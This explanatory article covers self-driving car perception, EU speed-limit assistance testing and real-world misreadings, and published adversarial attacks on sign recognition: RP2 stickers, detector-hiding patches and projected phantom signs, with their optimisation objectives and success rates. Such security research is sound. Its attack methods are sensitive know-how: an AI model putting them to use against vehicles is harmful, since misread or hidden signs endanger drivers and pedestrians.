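# Perception sensors in self-driving cars: road-sign recognition, LiDAR and semantic segmentation, and how each can be attacked

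## From sensor signal to driving decision

In an automated car, software does some or all of the steering, accelerating and braking. The software gets information about the road from cameras, radar and LiDAR, which measures distance by sending out laser light and analysing the reflection. Neural networks turn the sensor signals into a description of the surroundings, including objects such as pedestrians, parked cars and stop signs. The sensors and software that produce this description are called the perception stack. Software called the planner uses the description to choose the car's path and speed, and a controller turns the plan into commands to the steering, motor and brakes.

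Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), who surveyed 48 studies of attacks on perception, stress that each step in this chain relies on the previous step being right. An error in perception can therefore lead to an error in planning and then a wrong command to the brakes. Researchers have spent almost a decade causing such errors on purpose. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2022) collected 53 papers from 2017 to 2021 on the security of AI in automated driving, and more than 86% of them dealt with perception.

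One street scene can illustrate most of the steps from sensor signal to driving decision. A car approaches a junction at 60 km/h. A stop sign stands on the right, with a parked car just in front of it, and a pedestrian is about to step out from behind the parked car.

### What the sensors measure

The comparison below follows *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026). The typical uses come from *All You Need for Object Detection* (2025).

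| Sensor | Measures | Lacks | Typical use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Colour, texture, printed text | Distance, except by estimation; weak in poor light and bad weather | Traffic signs, pedestrians |
| LiDAR | Distance and 3D shape | Printed content; weak in rain and fog | Distance to obstacles, mapping |
| Radar | Distance and relative speed, also in darkness and fog | Fine outlines, printed content | Speed of moving objects |

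A camera image does not record distance. An object of size L at distance D appears in the image with size s = f × L / D, where f is the focal length. This size depends only on the ratio of L to D for a given lens, so a sign 0.75 m wide at 20 m and a sign 1.5 m wide at 40 m cover the same number of pixels. Software has to work out D from other clues, such as the usual size of a stop sign or the difference between the views of two cameras.

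LiDAR fills that gap by producing a point cloud, the set of 3D points measured in one sweep. The points on the parked car directly show its position and shape. The stop sign appears as a flat octagon on a post, but the coordinates don't include its lettering, so a car with LiDAR and no camera could avoid the post but could not obey the sign.

Radar sends out radio waves, typically at 77 to 79 GHz, and uses the echo to measure an object's distance and its speed towards or away from the car. The speed measurement is valuable when somebody starts to walk into the road. However, *A Survey of Multi-sensor Fusion Perception for Embodied AI* (2025) notes that radar points are sparser than LiDAR points and trace the contours of objects poorly, which makes it hard to separate a pedestrian from a parked car beside them.

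All three sensors also fail without being attacked. A scratched lens or fog can make a car miss a pedestrian, just as an attack can. Possenti and colleagues sort the causes of these failures into hardware damage, the environment, poor calibration, software errors and combinations of these. They also published a toolkit with 94 routines that imitate such faults in recorded data.

### From detections to the brakes

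The camera image goes first to an object detector, a neural network that outputs the position, class and confidence score of each object. The position is usually a box drawn around the object. Suppose the detector gives the parked car a score of 0.97, the stop sign 0.90 and the half-hidden pedestrian 0.55. The software keeps only detections that score above a threshold. A threshold of 0.5 keeps all three, but a threshold of 0.6 drops the pedestrian, which is a missed detection. Lowering the threshold keeps the pedestrian but also lets in more false detections, such as a shadow reported as a person, and no threshold removes both kinds of error.

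Neural networks tend to overestimate their confidence, especially on data unlike their training data, according to Houben, Abrecht and colleagues (2021) in *Inspect, Understand, Overcome*. A score of 0.97 therefore can't be read as a 97% chance of being right. This is a problem for security because attackers use unusual inputs.

Boxes describe objects well but not surfaces, so many systems add semantic segmentation, in which a network assigns every pixel or LiDAR point a class such as road, pedestrian or car. In the example, segmentation marks where the road surface ends and the pavement begins. A separate detector processes the point cloud and returns 3D boxes with their own scores.

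Sensor fusion then combines the data or the detections of several sensors into one description. Early fusion joins the raw or lightly processed data, for example by projecting LiDAR points onto the camera image before a network extracts features from both. It needs exact calibration, because a small error in the assumed camera position shifts every projected point. Late fusion combines the detections that each sensor's software has produced separately. For the parked car, the system projects the LiDAR's 3D box into the camera image and divides the area it shares with the camera's box by the total area the two boxes cover. If the result exceeds a set threshold, the system treats the two boxes as one object, with its class from the camera and its distance from the LiDAR.

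When the camera software reports a pedestrian and the LiDAR software reports nothing, the system needs a rule for deciding which result to use. Khan and colleagues warn that attackers can target that rule. Adding sensors does not automatically make a car safer either. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tested five methods of combining camera and radar and found that moderate tampering with the camera input alone severely degraded both object detection and distance estimation.

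A self-driving car rarely acts on a single frame. A tracker links detections from frame to frame, estimates how each object moves and keeps track of the object when the detector misses it briefly. The tracker accepts an object after it has appeared in a set number of consecutive frames, and drops it after a set number of consecutive misses. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) lists these numbers as 4 and 6 for Apollo, Baidu's driving software, and as 4 and 40 for a tracker from the research literature. At 20 frames per second, the tracker would keep a stop sign for 0.3 seconds after its last detection with the Apollo values, and for 2 seconds with the others.

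Prediction software extends the tracks into the future, and the planner compares them with the car's intended path. In the example, the planner should find two reasons to stop, the sign and the pedestrian, and the controller should brake. *SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) traces how missed objects can lead to collisions, false objects to needless braking, and missed signs to traffic violations, though only if the car has no map data that would reveal the sign.

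### Separate modules, single networks and human drivers

So far the scene has passed through separate modules, each with its own task. Engineers like this design because they can find the module at fault, for example by checking whether the pedestrian was in the list of detections. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that its weakness is in the connections between modules. A detector can do well on detection scores that have little to do with good driving, and the planner receives a simplified description that omits some of the original information.

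End-to-end driving addresses that complaint by training one system to go from sensor data to a driving command or a planned path. Early versions mapped a camera image straight to a steering angle. Most newer versions keep intermediate steps. UniAD, which Guan and colleagues regard as a turning point, still detects, tracks, maps and predicts, but its training organises all these tasks around the final plan. *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (2026) calls this middle way "modular end-to-end".

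In 2022, Shen and colleagues wrote that end-to-end designs served only for demonstrations. By 2026, *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) argued that they were displacing modular pipelines as the dominant strategy, with supervised driver assistance as the near-term product. The robotaxi company Waymo uses a hybrid design. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a fast component that fuses camera, LiDAR and radar data into objects, alongside a vision-language model (a network that processes images and text together) for scenes that need more complex reasoning. Tesla uses an end-to-end system that relies on cameras alone. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Waymo argues that better AI cannot fully make up for inadequate sensing. Axios considers the dispute unsettled.

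All of these designs are vulnerable to hostile inputs. *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) reports successful attacks on end-to-end systems, which it describes as expected, and on systems that fuse several sensors, which it describes as surprising.

What a perception error leads to also depends on who is driving. The engineering association SAE International defines six levels of automation:

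- Level 0 covers warnings and momentary help, including automatic emergency braking.
- Level 1 systems control either steering or speed, and Level 2 systems control both. The human must supervise constantly.
- Level 3 systems drive by themselves under set conditions, but a human must take over on request.
- Level 4 systems need no human driver within a limited area or set of conditions, and Level 5 systems need none anywhere.

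The main division is between Levels 2 and 3. With driver assistance, the person behind the wheel is still driving, even with their feet off the pedals, according to PAVE's public handout *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). From Level 3 upwards, the system performs the complete driving task, as defined in SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). Driverless operation is no longer rare. Tsui's *ML at Waymo* (2026) reports more than 170 million miles without a human driver up to December 2025. If a Level 2 car misses the stop sign, an attentive driver can still brake, but in a robotaxi another sensor, the map or the tracker has to correct the error.

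### Why metres matter

Whether anyone or anything can make it good in time is a question of distance. The example car travels at 60 km/h, or 16.7 m/s. Assume that it can brake at 7 m/s², a hard stop. The braking distance is the square of the speed divided by twice the deceleration:

16.7² / (2 × 7) ≈ 20 m

If the perception stack reports the pedestrian half a second late, the car travels another 8 m before the brakes act and needs about 28 m in all to stop. For a pedestrian who steps out 25 m ahead, a car without the delay stops with 5 m to spare, while the delayed car has less than 17 m left for braking and hits the pedestrian at about 24 km/h. At a gentler deceleration of 3.4 m/s², which Wang and colleagues use as a safe value, the car would need 41 m even without the delay.

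Some detectors recognise signs from much farther away than others. Wang and colleagues filmed an unaltered stop sign from 45 m down to 4 m and ran the video through several widely used detectors. Faster R-CNN, a relatively slow and accurate network, found the sign at every distance. YOLO v5, a faster type, found it in 98.7% of frames at 20 to 25 m, in 52.3% at 30 to 35 m and never beyond 40 m. The older YOLO v2 never found it beyond 20 m, which is too late for a car at 60 km/h to stop, even without an attack.

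An attack therefore has to hide the sign during a limited part of the car's approach. Hiding it at 60 m achieves little if the detector finds it at 40 m. Hiding it only in the last few metres achieves nothing, because by then the car is either already braking for the sign or too close to stop.

### Attacks on the network and attacks on the car

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a neural network give a wrong answer. Given a network f and an input x, the attacker looks for a change δ, within some limit, that makes f(x + δ) incorrect. The limit may require the change to be too faint for people to notice. For an adversarial patch, which is a printed pattern placed in the scene, the limit is on the printed area. A hiding attack prevents the car from detecting a real sign, and an appearing attack makes it detect a sign that is not there. The LiDAR equivalents are the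 removal attack, which erases a real object's points from the point cloud, and the injection attack, which adds points that correspond to no real object.

How hard it is to find δ depends on what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the target network fully and can calculate how each change to the input shifts the output. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks this knowledge and often builds the attack on their own network, hoping that it will transfer, or also work on the different network in the car. Of the attacks that Shen and colleagues reviewed, two thirds were white-box, only 9.3% were black-box, and the rest assumed partial knowledge. *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks*, by contrast, reports that nearly all attacks in its sample needed no knowledge of the system. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because an attacker can know a detector fully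 without knowing anything about the rest of the car.

An attack designed for one network often works poorly on another. Wang and colleagues printed a manipulated stop sign from an earlier research team's original images and tested it on a different Faster R-CNN network, the same type the sign was designed to fool. The sign fooled it in 5.2% of cases overall. Wang and colleagues suspect that differences in training caused the low success rate.

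Attackers can intervene at three points. They can alter the scene itself with stickers, projected light or oddly shaped objects, which the sensors then record accurately. They can interfere with the signal on its way into the sensor, for instance by shining a laser into a LiDAR or sending false echoes to a radar. They can also tamper with the training data to plant a backdoor, so that the network works normally until a chosen trigger comes into view. One study in the collection of Shen and colleagues put such a trigger on a roadside billboard. Changes to the scene made up 63.0% of the attacks in that collection and interference with sensors 27.8%, while attacks that required access to the software or its development were rare.

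Most of these studies measured only model-level success, meaning whether the attack fooled a neural network in single frames. An attack succeeds at the system level if it changes what the whole vehicle system shows or does, for example by making the car run a stop sign. Shen and colleagues found system-level tests in only a quarter of the works they surveyed, and in 7.4% of those on camera object detection, the most popular target.

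The two measures can differ greatly. Wang and colleagues took published attacks on stop signs, printed the signs, filmed them on a real road and fed the resulting detection rates into a simulated car with a tracker, a planner and brakes. The most effective attack made the detector miss the sign 71.2% of the time, averaged over all distances, yet the simulated car stopped correctly in every run, at 25, 30 and 35 mph, under every attack. The attacks were weak at the distances that mattered for braking. At 30 mph the car needs about 15 m to brake, and at 15 to 20 m the detector still recognized the sign in 90.4% of frames under one typical attack, more than enough for the tracker to keep following it.

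That result is only partly reassuring, because the attacks had not been designed with a car in mind. When Wang and colleagues redesigned them around the distances that matter for braking, the share of runs in which the car failed to stop at the sign rose by around 70 percentage points on average. Against YOLO v5 at 35 mph, the attack succeeded in all ten runs, up from none. At 25 mph, the car can begin to brake much later. The detector still found the sign at 10 to 15 m in about 96% of frames, and the redesigned attack failed in every run. After a further adjustment, it succeeded in one run out of ten.

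## The speed-limit reader in new European cars

The stop-sign experiments used research detectors and a simulated car, but cars on sale also read signs. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2019/2144* (2019) requires cars, buses, vans and lorries to have intelligent speed assistance, a system that informs the driver of the speed limit and reacts when the vehicle exceeds it. The requirement has applied to new vehicle types since 6 July 2022 and to every new vehicle since 7 July 2024.

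The system only assists drivers, who can exceed the limit it displays or switch it off, although it comes back on each time they start the car. The law does not require a camera, and the limit may come from road signs, signals sent by roadside infrastructure, map data or a mixture. The European Commission's detailed rules, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021), describe a camera combined with satellite positioning and a digital map as the most reliable option.

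### How the law tests sign reading

A new system has to pass three tests of its ability to determine the limit.

| Test | Conditions | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Signs showing a number | At least three different signs, both ordinary and electronic, none of them stored in the car's map | Correct limit on display within 2 seconds of passing each sign |
| Signs that imply a limit | At least three different signs, such as the start of a town or the end of a limit | Limit matches an official catalogue, also within 2 seconds |
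| Road test | 400 km of public roads, at least a quarter each on urban roads, other non-urban roads and motorways, and at least 15% in darkness | Correct limit for 90% of the distance, and for 80% on each type of road |

The rule about the map in the first test makes it hard to pass without a camera. It is meant to check that the system notices temporary signs at roadworks, which a stored map cannot contain. A manufacturer could also meet the rule with live information from other vehicles.

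The conditions are easy for the system. The signs must be undamaged, uncovered and in clear view for at least one second, with no fog, heavy rain, snow or blinding sun. The two-second allowance is also generous, since a car at 60 km/h is 33 m past the sign by then.

### From pixels to a speed limit

A speed-limit reader first picks out regions of the camera image that might contain a sign. Early systems did this with handwritten rules about colour and shape. A program kept the red pixels and then tested whether they formed a ring. One way to do this was to calculate the possible circle centres for each edge pixel and keep the centres that many pixels shared. Such rules are fast and easy to inspect, but they can miss signs when evening light shifts colours or old paint fades, and they can mistake red, round shop signs for road signs.

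A neural object detector learns from labelled street images instead of using handwritten rules. It recognises faded or tilted signs much more reliably, provided the training images included some. However, engineers can't directly read the rule it has learned, so they can't easily predict which unusual inputs will fool it.

A classifier then assigns the region to a class, such as "limit 80". Older systems compared the region with stored templates, or measured its edges and passed the measurements to a statistical classifier. Newer ones use a neural network, sometimes the same one that found the sign. The signs for 30, 50, 60 and 80 share a red ring and a final zero, so the classifier has to distinguish them by the shape of the first digit, which covers only a few pixels at a distance.

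The software next confirms the reading by majority vote over several frames. At 20 frames per second, a sign in view for one second provides 20 readings. The vote would almost never be wrong if the classifier misread 5% of frames at random, but real errors tend to repeat. If mud makes an 8 look like a 3 in every frame, the vote will also return a 3.

Even a correctly read sign may not apply to the car. In the example, the classifier reads the 80 correctly, but the sign is meant for drivers leaving the motorway. The software can work this out from the sign's position relative to the lane markings, any arrow underneath it and the car's path. The correct response also depends on the vehicle type and location. The European Commission publishes a catalogue of the expected response to each sign, by country and vehicle category. In Belgium, the sign for the end of a built-up area means 90 km/h for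 a car, or 70 km/h if the system can tell that it is in a region with the lower limit. The sign looks the same in both cases, so the system cannot determine the limit from the camera image alone.

### The map as a check

Satellite positioning places the car on a digital map that stores a speed limit for each stretch of road. If the camera reports 80 and the map gives 120, the car may have reached new roadworks, or it may have misread the exit sign. The system needs a rule for choosing between the two limits.

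Some invented numbers show why the choice is difficult. Assume that one stretch of road in 50 has a new limit of 80 that is missing from the map, and that the camera reports 95% of these signs. On the other stretches, it wrongly reports an 80 limit once in 200. The probability that a reported 80 is real is then:

(0.02 × 0.95) / (0.02 × 0.95 + 0.98 × 0.005) ≈ 0.79

About one report in five is false, even with a good camera. A car that always trusted the map would avoid these errors, but it would also ignore every new roadworks sign. A map can also reveal deliberate tampering with a permanent sign, because the sign no longer matches the stored limit, but it offers little protection against a fake temporary sign.

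Maps also go out of date. Manufacturers must offer map updates at least once a year, free for the first seven years of the vehicle's life. Bosch's *Connected speed limit information* describes conventional navigation maps as often outdated, particularly where there are LED signs or roadworks. Bosch has an interest in this claim because it sells a live data service as the remedy, but the field tests below support it. Some production cars also store the locations where they detected signs, which affects how well sticker attacks work on these cars.

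Once the system has determined the speed limit, it displays the limit and reacts if the car is going faster. In a car with an audible warning, the display flashes within 1.5 seconds and a sound follows after 3 to 6 seconds, sooner if the car is far over the limit. Other cars reduce engine power and may brake gently, at no more than 3 m/s², unless the driver presses the accelerator harder. If the system has no usable sign, it may display an assumed limit, but only with a question mark next to it.

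### The German benchmark and what it left out

In a 2011 competition, a neural-network entry outperformed human volunteers at the classification step. The competition used the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, which consists of more than 50,000 images in 43 classes, cut out of video from German roads. *Man vs. Computer* (Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues, 2012) compared the programs with the volunteers. The best entry, which averaged the outputs of several neural networks, classified 99.46% of the test images correctly. The volunteers averaged 98.84%, and the best individual reached 99.22%. A random forest, an older method that combines many decision trees, reached 96.14%.

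The winning entry misclassified about 68 of the 12,630 test images, so reading road signs looked like a solved problem 15 years ago.

The benchmark tested only classification, though. People had already found the signs and cropped the images around them, so a network could not overlook a sign or report one that did not exist. Every image belonged to one of the 43 classes, so the networks never had to answer "none of these", whereas a car's camera also records advertisements, house numbers and foreign signs. The networks also did not have to decide whether a sign applied to a particular lane, vehicle or time of day. A car with a perfect classifier would still display 80 on the motorway if it assigned the exit sign to the wrong lane.

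### Misread limits on real roads

Thatcham Research, a British organisation that assesses vehicles for insurers, has tested how well the complete systems work. Its engineers drove three cars for more than three weeks, covering a little over 4,500 miles on many types of road. They calculated accuracy over the distance driven, as the European road test does, and recorded whether each car showed the right limit whenever the limit changed. Auto Express reported the results in *In-car speed limit warning tech fails to read road signs*.

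| Car | Correct by distance | Correct at limit changes |
|---|---|---|
| MG ZS | 91.3% | 74.3% |
| Tesla Model Y | Nearly 98% | 82.6% |
| BMW i5 | 98.39% | 90.3% |

All three cars were right for more than 90% of the distance driven, the minimum European law requires. But the MG got about one in four limit changes wrong, and the BMW about one in ten.

The two measures differ because most of the distance consists of long stretches where the limit stays the same. On a 100 km route with 100 limit changes, a car that got 25 of them wrong and showed the wrong limit for 400 m each time would be wrong for 10 km. It would score 90% by distance and pass, but its accuracy would be only 75% at the limit changes, when the driver most needs the information. The 25% in the Auto Express headline therefore refers to limit changes, not driving time.

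Three cars on British roads are too small a sample to give an error rate for all new cars in Europe, but the results show that a system can pass the distance test and still make frequent mistakes. A consumer rating does not rule out such mistakes either. According to Autocar's *Call for action as speed limit assist tech fails real-world tests*, the safety organisation Euro NCAP had already tested and rated the systems in these cars, using a 60-mile drive on mixed roads. In heise online's *Traffic sign recognition and ISA*, a reviewer also found sign recognition in another MG model, the MG4, far too error-prone.

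The Tesla's errors were usually 10 mph too high or too low, while the BMW was wrong less often but by a wider margin. *Real-world testing reveals weaknesses in intelligent speed assist approval framework* (Awan, 2026) reports that all three cars sometimes displayed limits that do not exist in British law, including 5, 10, 15 and 100 mph. Thatcham's engineer Yousif Al-Ani recommends filtering out such values. That would be an easy improvement, but it would not catch a 30 misread as a 50, because both are legal limits.

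Thatcham wants regulators to count limit changes as well as distance. Al-Ani suggests a minimum of 90%, which only the BMW would have reached, narrowly. The Commission must report on the accuracy and error rate of these systems in real driving by 7 July 2027.

### Why cars misread limits

Nobody attacked the cars in Thatcham's test. Ordinary roads have plenty of signs that are hard to interpret, and the European road test leaves many of them out of the score.

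Signs for an exit or a neighbouring lane are a common cause of errors. The camera reads the number correctly, but the software applies it to the car's own lane. Lorries and coaches cause a similar error in countries where they carry their own maximum speed on a round sticker at the back. A car following a lorry may have that sticker in view for minutes, so requiring the number to appear in many frames does not prevent the error. The software has to detect that the sticker is moving with the traffic.

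Worn, dirty or hidden signs cause the reader to miss limits, and the car then keeps displaying the previous one. The road test excludes signs that are twisted, missing, or behind leaves or parked vehicles, unless the manufacturer asks to include them. Testers may also disregard a false detection if a stationary sign that did not apply looked very realistic. This is sensible for comparing products fairly, but it means that approval provides little evidence of how a car would respond to a convincing fake.

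The LEDs in electronic signs may switch on and off too quickly for people to notice, but a camera with a short exposure can capture some of them while they are off and record a digit with pieces missing. The Commission's catalogue therefore calls for electronic signs to refresh at least 1,000 times per second, though older signs may be slower. In Thatcham's test, the Tesla had trouble with LED signs and on rural roads where its map data was weaker.

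Conditional limits apply only at certain times, in wet weather or to certain vehicles. To follow "30, Monday to Friday, 7 to 17 h", a car has to read the small plate below the sign and check the day and time. The European rules don't require this. A system that cannot account for the condition may assume the most common situation. The road test normally leaves such ambiguous signs out of the score.

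### When the car has to obey the sign

With speed assistance, a misread sign usually causes an unnecessary beep or a missing one. The driver can see the real sign and remains responsible, and the car's manual has to say so. A misreading is more dangerous when the driver links the speed-limit reader to adaptive cruise control, which adjusts the car's speed automatically. Thatcham warns that an implausible reading can then cause harsh braking or acceleration.

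From Level 3 upwards, no driver is checking the signs while the system is active, so heise online concludes that such a car must observe every speed limit. The European rules for speed assistance do not test this, since they allow the function to switch off while an automated system controls the speed. According to the British Insurance Brokers' Association (BIBA, 2026), Britain's draft safety principles for automated vehicles include obeying traffic rules and take careful and competent human drivers as the standard. An error at one limit change in ten would be hard to reconcile with that standard.

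A driverless car also has to handle the difficult signs that are excluded from a speed-limit reader's score. If a branch hides the number, the car still has to choose a speed. Choosing the higher limit risks speeding, while choosing the lower one may mean braking when the drivers behind don't expect it. The car must also obey stop signs, no-entry signs and turning bans, which a speed-limit reader doesn't have to recognise.

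Finally, the car needs the information earlier. Speed assistance may display a limit two seconds after the sign, but a driverless car should already have slowed down when it gets there. To go from 100 to 50 km/h (27.8 to 13.9 m/s) at a comfortable 2 m/s², it must start braking at a distance of:

(27.8² − 13.9²) / (2 × 2) ≈ 145 m

At that distance, a sign 0.6 m wide covers only about 8 pixels in a camera with a focal length of 2,000 pixels. At 80 m it covers 15 pixels, the size of the smallest images in the German benchmark. A car that waited until then would have to brake at 3.6 m/s², even if it needed no time to confirm the reading. For permanent signs, the map can supply the limit well in advance. At new roadworks, the car depends on its camera unless it receives live data or the road authority lowers the limit in stages.

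## Stickers, shadows and light on a stop sign

The cars in Thatcham's test misread signs that nobody had altered. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues deliberately caused a misreading by putting black and white stickers on a real stop sign, which a neural network then classified as a 45 mph speed limit sign. The stickers looked like graffiti, which most drivers expect and ignore.

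Many earlier attacks changed digital images, where an attacker can adjust every pixel by an amount too small to notice. A street sign is harder to attack because the attacker cannot change the background, the camera may not pick up faint changes, a printer cannot reproduce every colour, and the distance and angle change as the car approaches. The Robust Physical Perturbations (RP2) method deals with all of these in one formula.

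### What RP2 optimises

RP2 searches for the pattern δ that makes this sum as small as possible:

λ ‖M · δ‖ + NPS + average over all i of J(f(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M · δ)), y*)

The first term keeps the change small. M is a mask, a grid of zeros and ones that confines the pattern to chosen areas of the sign. The double lines measure how strongly the pattern alters the pixels in those areas, and λ sets the weight of this measure.

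The non-printability score (NPS) penalises colours that a printer can't produce. For each colour in the pattern, the program multiplies together its distances from all the printable colours, so the product is zero if the colour matches one of them. The score is the sum of these products.

The last term makes the attack work from many positions. Each xᵢ is an image of the sign at a particular distance and angle and in particular light. Some were real photographs, and the program made others by cropping, brightening or distorting images. Tᵢ fits the pattern to the image, for example by rotating it when the sign is rotated. The classifier is f, the class the attacker wants is y*, and the loss J is small when the classifier's output is close to y*.

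An example with invented numbers shows the effect of averaging. Let J be the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the classifier assigns to "speed limit 45". A pattern that gives a probability of 99% at one distance and 5% at two others has losses of 0.01, 3.0 and 3.0, which average 2.0. A pattern that gives 70% at all three distances has an average loss of 0.36, so RP2 selects it over the first, even though its highest probability is lower.

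### The stop sign in the laboratory and on the road

Eykholt and colleagues built two classifiers. One was trained on 17 types of American sign and classified 91% of its test images correctly. The other was trained on the German benchmark, with American stop signs replacing the German ones, and reached 95.7% accuracy, well below the 99.46% of the benchmark's winning entry.

In the stationary tests, the team photographed the altered signs from 15 combinations of distance and angle, between 1.5 and 12 m away. For the drive-by tests, they fixed a smartphone in a car, started recording about 76 m from the sign and drove past at up to 20 mph. They classified every tenth frame. An attack counted as successful only if the classifier had classified the unaltered sign correctly and assigned the altered one the wrong label that the attacker had chosen.

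| Classifier | Alteration | Stationary | Drive-by |
|---|---|---|---|
| American signs | Poster over the whole sign | 100% | 100% |
| American signs | Stickers resembling graffiti | 66.7% | – |
| American signs | Stickers resembling abstract art | 100% | 84.8% |
| German benchmark | Stickers resembling abstract art | 80% | 87.5% |

Each stationary percentage comes from only 15 positions, so 66.7% means ten positions. All five failures of the graffiti stickers occurred within about 3 m of the sign, where a car would be too close for the result to matter. Some successes were narrow. From 1.5 m at an angle of 45°, the American classifier gave the sign with abstract stickers a score of 0.37 for "speed limit 45" and 0.31 for "stop".

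A more serious limitation is that the attack targeted a classifier of cropped signs. The researchers cut the sign out of each image by hand, so the network never had to find it. When they cropped more loosely and at random, the abstract stickers made the American classifier give the chosen wrong answer in 70% of cases and any wrong answer in 90%. For the other classifier, the figures were 60% and 100%.

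### The objection from a moving car

*NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (Lu, Sibai and colleagues, July 2017) argued that such attacks would fail against a moving car. The car's camera records the sign many times at different sizes, and a pattern that works at one distance fails at others, so the car could take a majority vote over the frames.

They tested this with older attack methods, which optimise a pattern for a single image. They printed altered stop signs on ordinary paper and photographed them from 0.5 and 1.5 m, to imitate a full-sized sign a few metres away. At the shorter distance, the YOLO detector found 29% of the signs altered by one method, compared with 65% of the unaltered signs. At the longer distance, it found 27% of the altered signs and 28% of the unaltered ones. The attack had almost no effect there, but the detector was already missing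 most of the unaltered signs, so there were few detections to prevent. Patterns designed against a classifier were coarser, and one type worked better from farther away. In a separate test, the team drove towards altered signs with a camera behind the windscreen. The detector rarely misread the signs, and in one case it mistook a sign for a sports ball in only two frames.

RP2 averages over distances, so it was a better test of the objection. In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017), Lu, Sibai and colleagues ran the RP2 team's images and videos through YOLO and Faster R-CNN. Both detectors found the altered signs about as well as unaltered ones.

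Lu and colleagues attributed the difference between classifiers and detectors to cropping. A sign cropped exactly along its edge and scaled to 32 × 32 pixels looks much the same from 5 m away as from 40 m. A detector has to find the sign itself, and its boxes are often slightly too large, too small or off-centre, so the pattern reaches the network in varying positions, along with part of the background. The team claimed only that nobody had yet fooled a detector with a physical sign, not that detectors were immune.

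That changed within two months, when three of the four objectors made physical objects that fooled both detectors, though only with large alterations (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, 2017, *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*).

### Attacks on complete detectors

The RP2 team responded with *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018), in which Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues adapted their formula to YOLO v2. This detector divides the image into 19 × 19 cells and predicts five boxes for each cell, or 1,805 boxes in all. A single box with a high enough score for "stop sign" is enough for a detection. The new loss was therefore the highest stop-sign score in any box:

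J = max over all cells and boxes of P(stop sign)

Pushing this maximum below the detection threshold hides the sign completely. The researchers also moved and rotated the sign at random during optimisation, because their first patterns failed as soon as the sign changed position in the image. They replaced the first term of RP2 with a penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels. This produced smoother patterns, which still worked from farther away.

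They filmed each sign from 9 m away until it left the picture, then ran the same videos through Faster R-CNN to measure how well the attack transferred. The table gives the share of frames in which the detector missed the sign.

| Detector | Setting | Poster | Stickers |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2 (white-box) | Indoors | 85.6% | 85.0% |
| YOLO v2 (white-box) | Outdoors | 72.5% | 63.5% |
| Faster R-CNN (transfer) | Indoors | 85.9% | 58.9% |
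| Faster R-CNN (transfer) | Outdoors | 40.2% | 18.9% |

These results refute the claim that physical signs cannot fool detectors, but they do not resolve the objection about distance. At 30 mph, a car needs about 15 m to brake, so the whole test took place after the car should have started braking. The stickers also transferred poorly outdoors.

*ShapeShifter* (2018) directly attacked the object detector Faster R-CNN. In one drive-by test in a car park, the detector found a real stop sign every time but never recognised the altered one beside it. The attack changed the entire sign except for the word "STOP" and worked only from nearly straight ahead.

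In *Seeing isn't Believing* (2018), Zhao, Zhu and colleagues extended the attack's range to 25 m and its angle to 60°, using patches that covered 20 to 25% of the sign. Generating the patches with realistic street backgrounds raised the success rate against YOLO v3 from 31% to 53%. Also disrupting the network's intermediate calculations, as well as its final answer, raised it to 60%.

Their hiding attack worked best at long range. Averaged over four viewing angles, it made YOLO v3 miss the sign in 89% of frames at 20 to 25 m and in 70% at 10 to 15 m. In drives at 6 and 30 km/h, the detector missed the sign in 60 to 75% of frames. An appearing attack, which used a poster to imitate a stop sign, succeeded in 63 to 81% of frames.

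A majority vote across frames would not help against these attacks. A car at 30 km/h takes 0.6 seconds to travel from 15 m to 10 m from the sign, and a camera at 30 frames per second records 18 frames in that time. If the detector misses the sign in 70% of them, it detects the sign in about 5 frames and misses it in 13. A tracker may do better, as in the simulations by Wang and colleagues.

The study's highest success rate, 92.4% against YOLO v3, came from an indoor test. Outdoors, the rate was 53%. How well an attack worked on other detectors depended heavily on the network it was designed for. In outdoor tests, patches meant to hide the sign succeeded on other detectors in 58 to 78% of frames if they were made for Faster R-CNN, but mostly in less than 20% if they were made for YOLO v3.

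### How a camera records a sign

Unlike stickers, which stay on the sign for anyone to find, light can exploit the way a camera works to alter the image without leaving anything behind.

Each pixel of a camera sensor collects light for a short time, the exposure, and converts it into a number. Doubling the light or the exposure doubles the number, until the pixel reaches its maximum and records white. The camera shortens the exposure in sunshine and lengthens it at night. If a strong lamp makes the camera shorten the exposure, the rest of the image gets darker.

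Tiny red, green and blue filters over the pixels let the camera record colour. The silicon sensor also responds to near-infrared light, which people can't see. Infrared passes through all three colour filters and distorts the colours, so most cameras have another filter to block it. Some driver-assistance cameras let infrared in to improve their view at night.

Many sensors also have a rolling shutter, which reads the image row by row, so the bottom of the picture shows a slightly later moment than the top. If a lamp flickers while the camera reads the rows, some rows record it on and others off. The image then has bright and dark stripes, even though the lamp looks steady to a person.

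### Projected signs that last a fraction of a second

A projector can put the image of a road sign on a wall or a road. This flat patch of light can look like a real sign to a camera, which doesn't measure distance. In *Phantom of the ADAS*, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues tested such "phantoms" on two commercial driver-assistance systems, the Mobileye 630 and a Tesla Model X with two generations of hardware. They also hid phantom signs in a digital billboard advertisement, which made Tesla's Autopilot stop the car suddenly.

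According to Vumetric's *Split-Second Phantom Images Fool Autopilots* (2020), a phantom image shown for 0.42 seconds reliably fooled the Tesla, and an eighth of a second was enough for the Mobileye. At 20 frames per second, the phantoms last about eight frames and two or three frames, respectively. Apollo's tracker accepts an object after four consecutive frames, so it could reject the shorter phantom but not the longer one.

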